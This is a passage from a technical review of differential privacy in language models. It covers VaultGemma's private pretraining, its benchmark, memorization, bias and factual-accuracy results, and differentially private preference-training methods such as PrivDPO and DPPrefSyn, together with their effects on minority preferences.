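Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorized personal details from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning does not erase them. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. It was then the largest open model pretrained this way, so it offers the best available evidence of what a language model learns when DP applies to all of its training text.

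### Training data, guarantee and design

Google trained VaultGemma on the same data as Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained privately, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025). The data contain 13 trillion tokens, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Google had filtered out some personal information and unsafe text. It split long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens and packed short ones together. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

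*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains the guarantee informally. The model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide information that many sequences contain.

The design followed from experiments by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained smaller language models, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best way to spend a given amount of computation. The cost of training is roughly

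6 × parameters × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps.

Private training needs large batches to reduce the effect of the noise, so with a fixed amount of compute, something else has to be reduced, such as model size. McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size is typically at least ten times smaller with DP than without it. Ramesh and colleagues cite an example from these scaling laws in which, with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without.

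VaultGemma was trained with very large batches, which reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. Its expected batch size was 517,989 sequences, and its noise multiplier σ was 0.614. After division by the batch size, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times the clipping limit C. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 0.04 C, while the average of the clipped gradients can be at most C long. With a batch of 512 and the same σ, the noise would be about 38 C long, far longer than the gradient. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches.

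Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, going through each sequence about four times on average. Google trained the ordinary Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so a lack of text does not explain anything VaultGemma failed to learn.

### Benchmark results

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the approximate score from random guessing.

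| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported | 33 |
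| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. That is roughly right, though GPT-2 XL was clearly better at HellaSwag. GPT-2 XL's score on ARC-Challenge is doubtful because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 3 did far better on the easier science questions.

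VaultGemma lost 28.5 points on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts, but only 3.1 on SocialIQA, which asks what people are likely to feel or do in common situations. This difference is consistent with private training removing rare facts while preserving widely shared knowledge. However, Gemma 3 scored not far above chance on SocialIQA, so its score had less room to fall. GPT-2 XL, which was trained without DP, also does poorly on trivia, so a low TriviaQA score can result from a model being weak in general as well as from private training.

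### Two tests of memorization

To test memorization, Google sampled about a million sequences from the training data, spread evenly over its sources. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as exact if every token matched and as approximate if it differed by at most 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the sequences, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

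Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used the same lengths but chose sequences that a model was much more likely to have memorized. The sequences came from a benchmark built on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text. Each sequence appears at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and it isn't merely repetitive. After filtering, 14,460 sequences remained.

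| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of these sequences exactly. Some could be predictable text that a model can complete without having seen it, but others are not. In one case, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string computed from a file, and produced the second half. There are about 10²⁴ possible second halves, so it could not plausibly have guessed the right one by chance.

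VaultGemma's exact reproduction rate was 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. DP may not be the only reason, because larger models memorize more and Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. Diwan and colleagues did not test a model trained without DP that was as weak as VaultGemma. Such a model might also have reproduced fewer sequences.

They also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", filled in with common first names. In two cases, the output matched details of a real person that they could confirm online. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of memorization because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

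The two tests can both be right because they sampled different kinds of text. Most passages in a large collection have few copies, and Google's sample reflected this. Diwan and colleagues selected passages with at least five copies in the Pile, and these probably have many more in Google's data. At about four bytes per token, the Pile holds roughly 200 billion tokens, so Google's data set is about 65 times as large. A software license or famous speech that appears five times in the Pile could appear hundreds of times in Google's data.

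If VaultGemma reproduces 7.6% of such passages, a sample with more than about 40 of them would very likely have produced at least one match. For this explanation to hold, Google's sample of a million must have contained very few, perhaps because Google had removed many duplicates from its data or its sample. Outsiders cannot check this because Google does not report how often the sampled sequences recur.

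Neither test would detect everything the model has memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, because a model can encode a passage without reliably reproducing it in response to any prompt. It also counts near-duplicates as part of the training data, since a model trained on a copy with slightly different punctuation has in effect been trained on the passage. Counting only exact copies would therefore underestimate how often VaultGemma was trained on a text.

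### What the guarantee covers when a text is repeated

VaultGemma's guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. For a sequence that appears k times, the group privacy formula gives ε = 2k and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e^(2k) − 1)/(e² − 1).

The result is easy to interpret for a random hash, because a model that never saw the hash has almost no chance of completing it. Multiplying that chance by e^(2k) still leaves it negligible for the numbers of copies in the table, so δ alone limits the probability that training produces a model that completes the hash.

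| Copies | ε | δ, the limit on completing the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.000000007 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 (no limit) |

With one copy, the chance is at most about one in nine billion. With twelve copies the limit is 46%, and with thirteen the formula gives no limit. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, quotes a slightly looser version of the formula, which gives no limit once there are eleven copies.

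Google created some of these copies itself by sampling documents from better sources more often, up to seven times each, though fewer than three times for most sources. If a document of 2,000 tokens entered the data seven times, it would occupy at least fourteen sequences, and the formula would provide no guarantee for it. The formula also provides no guarantee for a person whose details appear on a dozen web pages.

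However, VaultGemma probably protects a sequence with thirteen copies far better than the formula suggests, because the formula applies to any private algorithm and must allow for the worst one. Ganesh shows how to compute an exact bound for DP-SGD by considering how many copies each batch is likely to contain. VaultGemma's training included a given sequence in about one batch in 24,500, so the chance that two of thirteen copies ever appeared in the same batch is about 1%. The copies therefore act much like a single record that the algorithm samples thirteen times as often. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) also obtains much tighter group guarantees by analyzing the algorithm directly.

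The signal-to-noise ratio from the earlier calculation, √T · k · q/σ, gives a rough idea of how many copies of a passage VaultGemma needs to memorize it. With T = 100,000 steps, a sampling rate q of 1 in 24,500 and σ = 0.614, the ratio is about 0.021k. The signal is a quarter as large as the noise with 12 copies, about equal to it with 50, and about 10 times as large with 500. If this is roughly right, most of the passages that Diwan and colleagues extracted had at least dozens of copies in Google's data, and many had hundreds.

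The same numbers apply to facts and norms, although the signal is weaker when the wording varies. If 20 web pages describe a local custom, its ratio is at most 0.4, so VaultGemma probably did not learn the custom from those pages, even though its data set is one of the largest ever used for private training.

### Stereotypes

In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B on four kinds of test. The study complements the experiments on private fine-tuning, in which the models had already learned stereotypes from ordinary pretraining.

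The models differed most clearly in how they scored sentences. The table shows how often each model gave the stereotypical version of a sentence a higher average probability per token. As before, 50% means no preference.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of a word | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, choice of a following sentence | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
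| CrowS-Pairs, nine types of bias | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias Type 1 | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias Type 2 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes on every test except WinoBias Type 2. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise keep the model from memorizing frequent associations between groups and traits. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how differential privacy works, because it suppresses rare patterns much more than frequent ones. If non-stereotypical statements are rarer than stereotypical ones, private training should have strengthened the preference for stereotypes.

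A simpler explanation is that VaultGemma is a weaker model overall, and has learned fewer stereotypes because it has learned less about which words go together. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also measured how often a model preferred a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one. On all three tests in the table that used this measure, VaultGemma scored lowest and Gemma 2 2B highest, the same order as in their preference for stereotypes. For example, when choosing a following sentence, VaultGemma preferred a meaningful one 86.9% of the time, Gemma 3 88.5% and Gemma 2 90.3%.

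Both parts of WinoBias use pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered pronoun. In a Type 1 sentence, such as "The manager hired the cleaner because she was reliable", the reader needs knowledge of the world to decide whom the pronoun refers to. In a Type 2 sentence, such as "The manager met the cleaner and thanked her", the grammar settles it. A model without gender stereotypes would score 50% on both types. VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical pronoun 61.6% of the time on Type 2, so it had evidently learned which jobs are associated with which gender. Its neutral score on Type 1 may mean only that it could not work out whom the pronoun referred to. Tenorio and colleagues instead take the similar Type 2 scores as a sign that DP does not matter when grammar is enough.

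In the second kind of test, the models continued prompts about men and women or about Black and white people. Automatic classifiers then rated the continuations for sentiment and for regard, which is how favorably a text portrays a group. The table shows the average gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Prompts and groups | Measure | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
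| BOLD, gender | Regard | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| BOLD, race | Regard | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| HolisticBias, gender | Regard | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HolisticBias, race | Regard | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| BOLD, gender | Sentiment | 2.6 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| BOLD, race | Sentiment | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| HolisticBias, gender | Sentiment | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| HolisticBias, race | Sentiment | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap in three of the four regard comparisons but in none of the sentiment comparisons. It also produced the least toxic text on HolisticBias. About 3.0% of its continuations about Black people and 2.2% of those about white people were toxic, compared with 5.3% and 3.2% for Gemma 3. Most of these differences are small, and no model was consistently the fairest.

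The other two kinds of test provide almost no evidence about bias, because the models could not do the tasks. In one, they had to predict income, reoffending or credit risk from a description of a person, sometimes after four or eight examples. VaultGemma's accuracy on income ranged from 49% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. On reoffending, the models often gave everyone the same answer, which makes the gap between groups zero. On credit risk with eight examples, the results list VaultGemma's accuracy as 0% and every gap as zero, so the zero gaps are not evidence of fairness. The prompts may have been too long, since Google's model card gives the model's input limit as 1,024 tokens.

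The last test, BBQ, has three-option multiple-choice questions about short texts. When the text contained the answer, VaultGemma chose correctly 31% to 36% of the time, about the same as guessing, while Gemma 2 2B was correct 45% to 50% of the time. When the text did not contain the answer, all three models chose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options about equally often, as a model picking at random would.

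### Factual accuracy

Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma on the Wikipedia topics from their GPT-J experiment. They again used FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated article that the real Wikipedia article supports.

| Model | Science articles created after 2020 | AI articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.5% | 43.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.4% | 51.9% | 26.6% |
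| Gemma 2 2B | 50.3% | 49.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 39.1% | 27.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was less accurate than both ordinary Gemma models on every set of topics, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap of about 11 points on science topics is much larger than the 2.6 points GPT-J lost from private fine-tuning at ε = 8. That makes sense, because GPT-J had done most of its learning before private training began.

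The comparison with GPT-2 XL is more informative because the two models have similar benchmark scores. They were about equally accurate on science topics, although the articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data and did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL. Many of the subjects are older than their articles, so GPT-2 XL could have learned about them elsewhere. Even so, VaultGemma seems to have gained little from the articles.

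On AI topics, by contrast, VaultGemma was 15.5 points more accurate than GPT-2 XL. This may be because thousands of web pages discuss ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion, while few discuss follicular drug delivery, another of the topics. That would fit the calculation above, but Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each topic appears in the training data. GPT-2 XL was also unlikely to do well on AI topics, since most of the products did not exist when it was released in 2019.

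At least one of these articles, on GPT-4.5, is too recent to have been in the training data for every Gemma model, although Ramesh and colleagues assume that all the articles probably were. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but Google had released Gemma 2 by July 2024, and VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data. Gemma 3 may therefore lead on AI topics partly because its data is newer, so Gemma 2 2B is the better comparison there.

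### What a capability-matched comparison would need

None of the ordinary models differs from VaultGemma only in lacking private training. Gemma 3 1B is the same size, but its training data include more languages. Gemma 2 2B shares the mix of sources but is larger and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Google also trained both to imitate the predictions of a larger model, a technique called distillation, which *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes for Gemma 2. VaultGemma would have lost its privacy guarantee if it had learned from an ordinary model trained on the same text, so part of its deficit may come from the lack of distillation. GPT-2 XL has similar benchmark scores but differs from VaultGemma in almost everything else.

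A better comparison would proceed as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model with VaultGemma's architecture, data, sequence length and batch size, without distillation, and save copies of it throughout training.
2. Pick the saved copy that predicts common, unseen text as well as VaultGemma does. Matching on trivia or stereotypes would hide the differences under study.
3. Train a smaller ordinary model to the same level. A copy from early in training has seen each fact fewer times, so it may lack rare facts for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy. If VaultGemma differs from both models in the same way, general weakness is an unlikely cause.
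4. Train further models with clipping only and with noise only, to find out which of them causes the difference.
5. Repeat each run with several random seeds. VaultGemma is a single model, and the private image classifiers of Berrada and colleagues varied widely between runs.
6. Compare the models on facts, norms and associations grouped by how often they appear in the data. Only Google can do this for VaultGemma, because outside auditors do not have the training corpus.

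Testing how a model answers questions would also require instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Google released VaultGemma without it, so existing results show how the model continues a text, not how an assistant built on it would respond when asked for its opinion. Both models in a pair would need the same instruction tuning, and any private data used for it would need its own privacy guarantee.

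Ramesh and colleagues consider a matched experiment at VaultGemma's scale infeasible for them because of the computation it requires. A smaller one would still be useful. For their scaling laws, McKenna and colleagues trained models of up to 778 million parameters with and without noise, using the same data and clipping, but the measurements they used were of training loss. Testing such pairs for rare facts and stereotypes would separate the effect of noise from the effects of model size and data, but not from the effect of clipping.

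## Private training on human preferences

Google released VaultGemma without any training in how to respond to users. Developers usually add this training later, partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they choose. Models learn from these choices behavior that is hard to specify with a single correct answer, such as tone, politeness and when to refuse. A privacy method that changes what a model learns from these preferences therefore affects its values quite directly.

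### How choices train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

One choice reveals which answer a person liked better but not by how much. To turn many choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward r:

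P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good answers.
2. Train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
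3. Adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two stages and needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as β · log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. Training then minimizes

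−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected one less likely.

### What needs protection

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a person's choices between answers to political or ethical questions can expose their beliefs or group membership. Often the choice is the only private part of the record. In one common data set, for example, the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries that people compared. Jiang and colleagues therefore protect only the choice. Their guarantee compares two data sets that differ in one reversed preference. At ε = 1, an observer who knows the prompt and both answers, and starts out thinking either choice equally likely, can become at most 73% sure which one the person made.

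In other cases the prompt is more sensitive than the choice. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about switching drugs. Hiding only which answer this person preferred would leave the illness exposed. Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both answers and the choice as one record. An ε of 1 for the choice alone is a different guarantee from an ε of 1 for the whole record, and results under one do not carry over to the other.

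Both guarantees apply to single records, not people. If someone's answers to ten questions all reflect the same political belief, the combined ε for that belief is 10. Choices can also leak before preference training begins, because developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen answers first. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers in each pair.

### Noisy gradients at every stage

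The most direct approach adds noise throughout the usual procedure. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) split the data into separate parts, one per stage, so that each stage can use the full privacy budget. In each stage they clip gradients, add Gaussian noise and pass the result to AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Noise inflates those sizes, so their version, DP-AdamW, subtracts the amount the noise is expected to add.

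They trained Llama-8B, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-7B on a public preference data set, then used another reward model to score the answers to 300 prompts. For Llama-8B with DPO, the average scores were:

| Optimizer | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that an ε between 2 and 5 balances privacy and quality well, but their results support this only weakly. A model trained at ε = 0 cannot learn anything from the data, yet it scored higher than one trained at ε = 1. The published algorithm also clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. Larger batches would then not dilute the noise, and a model with eight billion parameters should barely be able to learn, so the experiments may have used a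 different procedure from the one described. Chen and colleagues also measured behavior only by average reward, which cannot show whether a model became more honest or more polite.

Jiang and colleagues had much less success with noisy gradients. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using DPO with DP-SGD at ε = 16, protecting whole records. The model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without DP and 50% for guessing. Changing the clipping limit did not help. However, their general setup used batches of only 64 pairs, which suits ordinary DPO better than private training.

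### Noise only in the reward model

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model. They argue that private training distorts a language model more because the gradient of log π divides by π, which can be close to zero, so the gradient has no upper limit. Their reward model multiplies features from a frozen language model by trainable weights. Its gradient for one pair is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If every answer's feature vector has norm at most L, every gradient has norm at most 2L. A developer can then set the clipping limit to 2L, so that clipping never changes a gradient and only the noise distorts training.

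After this stage, the method needs no more private data. A public language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

Cho and Sun tested the method by training Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google chat model, on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with private DPO and with a version of RLHF that adds noise to both the reward model and the language model. The table shows how often each method scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on 8,000 held-out pairs.

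| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and language model | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the last two methods are scored by the total log-probability of the answer, which tends to be lower for long answers whatever their quality. Cho and Sun call the result a win rate, but it does not involve judging generated text. The private reward model's accuracy barely depends on ε, which they attribute to the limits of the frozen features.

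A single request, for the phone number of a named executive, illustrates the effect on behavior. The system returned an invented number when it chose among two or four answers, but refused when it chose among eight or more. The reward model evidently scored refusals higher, but it could select one only if the public model had generated one.

Their theory predicts when privacy should matter. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible behavior is at most proportional to

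d/n + d/(n²ε²),

where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. The second term is the cost of privacy. It shrinks faster than the first as data accumulate, so privacy costs most when data are scarce. But the theory assumes that everyone's choices follow the same reward function, which leaves out the case of groups that disagree.

### Flipping choices at random

If only the choice needs protection, a developer can use randomized response, which reverses each recorded choice with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and keeps it otherwise. At ε = 1, the probability of reversal is 0.269.

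Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. After the flips, the share of labels that favor A is

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639.

Flipping makes the 80/20 split look like 64/36, so opinion appears more evenly divided than it is. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a gap of 0.57 between the answers' rewards instead of 1.39.

Because the flip rate is public, the developer can correct for it:

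(0.639 − 0.269) / (1 − 2 × 0.269) = 0.80.

This recovers the true split on average, but dividing by 0.462 also multiplies the error in the observed share by about 2.2. With n labels, the observed share has a standard error of 0.48/√n, which the correction raises to 1.04/√n. Without flips, the standard error would be 0.40/√n. The total increase is a factor of 2.6 because flipping also moves the observed split closer to even, which makes it more variable. Matching the precision of unflipped labels would take nearly seven times as many labels.

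| Labels on the question | Standard error without flips | With flips and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 23.2 points |

With 10,000 labels, the private estimate will almost certainly fall between 77% and 83%, so it still shows the disagreement. With 20 labels, the estimate has about a one in seven chance of showing a tie or the wrong majority, compared with about one in 400 without the flips.

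The same happens when a few people dissent on a question that many have answered. In a set of 10,000 labels, the flips alone give the corrected count of dissenters a standard error of about 96. That error is small compared with 2,000 dissenters, but it makes 20 indistinguishable from zero. A reward model may do somewhat better than this, because it can learn about one question from similar ones.

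### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO builds this correction into DPO. For one pair, the DPO gradient is −βψv, where v is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still favors the rejected answer. If the person had made the opposite choice, the gradient would be the same except with ψ − 1 in place of ψ. Because the choice affects only this number, PrivDPO needs to add noise only to it.

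At ε = 1, PrivDPO adds 0.58 to ψ with probability 0.73 and subtracts 1.58 with probability 0.27, so the average is still ψ. Reversing the choice yields the same two possible results with their probabilities swapped, which satisfies the guarantee. The method is mathematically the same as flipping each label with probability 0.27 and correcting the gradient for the flip rate, so the 80/20 split example applies to PrivDPO too.

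Jiang and colleagues trained models with 2.8 to 32 billion parameters in a single pass through the data. The table shows how often three of the smaller models, trained on 161,000 pairs, correctly ranked test pairs from Anthropic's collection.

| Model | Flips without correction, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
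| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 62.7% | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

PrivDPO scored only 1.2 to 2.7 points lower than ordinary DPO at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 rated Qwen2.5-3B's answers after PrivDPO better than its answers before preference training 74.5% of the time, and better than the ordinary DPO model's answers 48.7% of the time.

Most of the results come from one training run per setting, but the pattern was similar on two other data sets, Reddit summaries and general instructions. PrivDPO also greatly reduced memorization of people's choices. On Anthropic's data, ordinary DPO made these choices 9.8 percentage points easier to guess on training pairs than on new ones. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points.

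The judge gave a single verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness for Anthropic's data, and also truthfulness and honesty for the general instructions. A private model could therefore have become more helpful and less honest without any change in its win rate.

### Synthetic preferences

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use private choices to label new, artificial pairs. Their method, DPPrefSyn, protects whole records and works as follows:

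1. Convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's.
2. Privately reduce these differences to 20 dimensions and group them into five clusters, on the assumption that people with similar tastes produce similar differences.
3. Train a small reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD.
4. Have a public language model write five answers to each of many public prompts.
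5. For each prompt, pick a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and use its reward model to label the best and worst of the five answers as chosen and rejected.

Developers can train any number of models on the artificial pairs without using more of the privacy budget. On Anthropic's data at ε = 2, GPT-4o picked the answers of a Pythia-2.8B model trained on artificial pairs over the data set's own chosen answers 56.5% of the time. The figure was 37.0% for private training on the real pairs and 38.7% for non-private training on them.

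A private method that beats ordinary training must be getting information from another source, and an obvious one here is the public model that writes the answers. Gao and Yang tested different public models at ε = 4 on OpenAssistant, which has 14,167 English training examples.

| Model trained | Real pairs, with DP | Artificial pairs written by Qwen-3-4B | Artificial pairs written by Llama-3-8B |
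|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

With Llama as the writer, the method did worse than private training on real pairs for two of the three models. Gao and Yang report that the method still has an advantage when all methods share the same prompts or the same writer, so the writer does not explain all of its advantage. But the writer does limit which values a model can learn, because the private choices only determine which of five machine-written answers counts as best. If an opinion never appears in the public model's answers, it cannot enter the artificial data, however many people hold it.

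### What averaging does without privacy

Ordinary preference training already favors majorities, because it fits one reward function to everyone. In the 80/20 example, that function gives answer A a reward 1.39 higher than answer B's. A system that always returns the answer with the highest reward will then return A, and the 20% will never get the answer they prefer.

DPO has a similar effect. With β = 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues used, a reward gap of 1.39 means that training has multiplied the odds of A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the labels had been flipped at ε = 1 without correction, the factor would be about 300, so this kind of privacy would make the model favor the majority's answer less strongly. Real training produces much smaller factors. The average gap on test pairs for Qwen2.5-3B without DP was 0.39, which corresponds to a factor of about 50. That would still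 move two equally likely answers to 98% and 2%.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examines a proposed remedy called MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then adjusts the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In a test on film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model had too few examples to be accurate. The paper's own method pools everyone's data to learn features that the groups share and uses each group's data only to weight those features. The experiments did not use DP, so a shortage of labels can harm a minority even without privacy noise.

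Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report accuracy by group, also without DP. They simulated 60 raters, of whom a third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model matched one group's choices 56.2% of the time and the others' 41.2% and 40.3%. Training separate models for clusters of similar raters raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. The paper calls the first group the majority, but all three had 20 raters, so the experiment shows the effect of conflicting preferences, not of being outnumbered. The single model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, so it poorly represents the reward models that companies use.

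### Does private preference training silence minorities?

The argument that private training changes what models learn from human preferences combines several effects, which do not all point the same way. Random flipping gives every label the same chance of being reversed. This exaggerates dissent unless the training corrects for the flips, in which case dissent is preserved on average. Flipping hides a view only when few labels record it, whether those labels come from a minority or from everyone who answered an obscure question, so a minority that accounts for 2,000 of 10,000 labels loses little.

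Clipping is more of a threat, because it weakens the dissenting labels most. In the earlier classifier example, a clipping limit of 0.1 turned an 80/20 split into 97.5% confidence, whereas flipping labels at ε = 1 would turn it into 64%. Two private methods can thus distort the same opinions in opposite directions, and ε alone is not enough to determine which distortion a model has. Cho and Sun's reward model avoids the distortion from clipping if the clipping limit is at least 2L.

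Privacy may do the most harm by weakening the remedies for averaging preferences across groups. Those remedies split the data by group, and in Cho and Sun's formula the error term for privacy is inversely proportional to the square of the number of records. If a group has a tenth of the data, the privacy term for its own reward model is 100 times as large as for a model trained on all the data, while the ordinary statistical term is only ten times as large.

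DPPrefSyn models several kinds of preference, but it discards any cluster with fewer than n/(K + 4) records, where n is the total number of records and K is the number of clusters, because very small clusters would need more noise to meet the same privacy guarantee. With five clusters, the cutoff is a ninth of the data, or 1,574 of the 14,167 records in OpenAssistant. A distinct preference found in 10% of the records would therefore have no reward model of its own, however consistent it was, because of the cutoff rather than the noise itself.

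The main results for the four private methods are not broken down by annotator group. Win rates and average rewards don't show how well a model fits a minority's preferences, since a model that fits only the preferences of the 80% can score well on both. A direct test would be to train one shared reward model and several group-specific ones on the same choices, each with and without DP, and compare accuracy within each group as its number of labels falls from thousands to twenty. If the shared model predicted the minority's choices poorly even without DP, the error would come from averaging. If the minority's own model predicted them well until DP was added, the loss in accuracy would come from DP.

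## Federated training on the opinions of different groups

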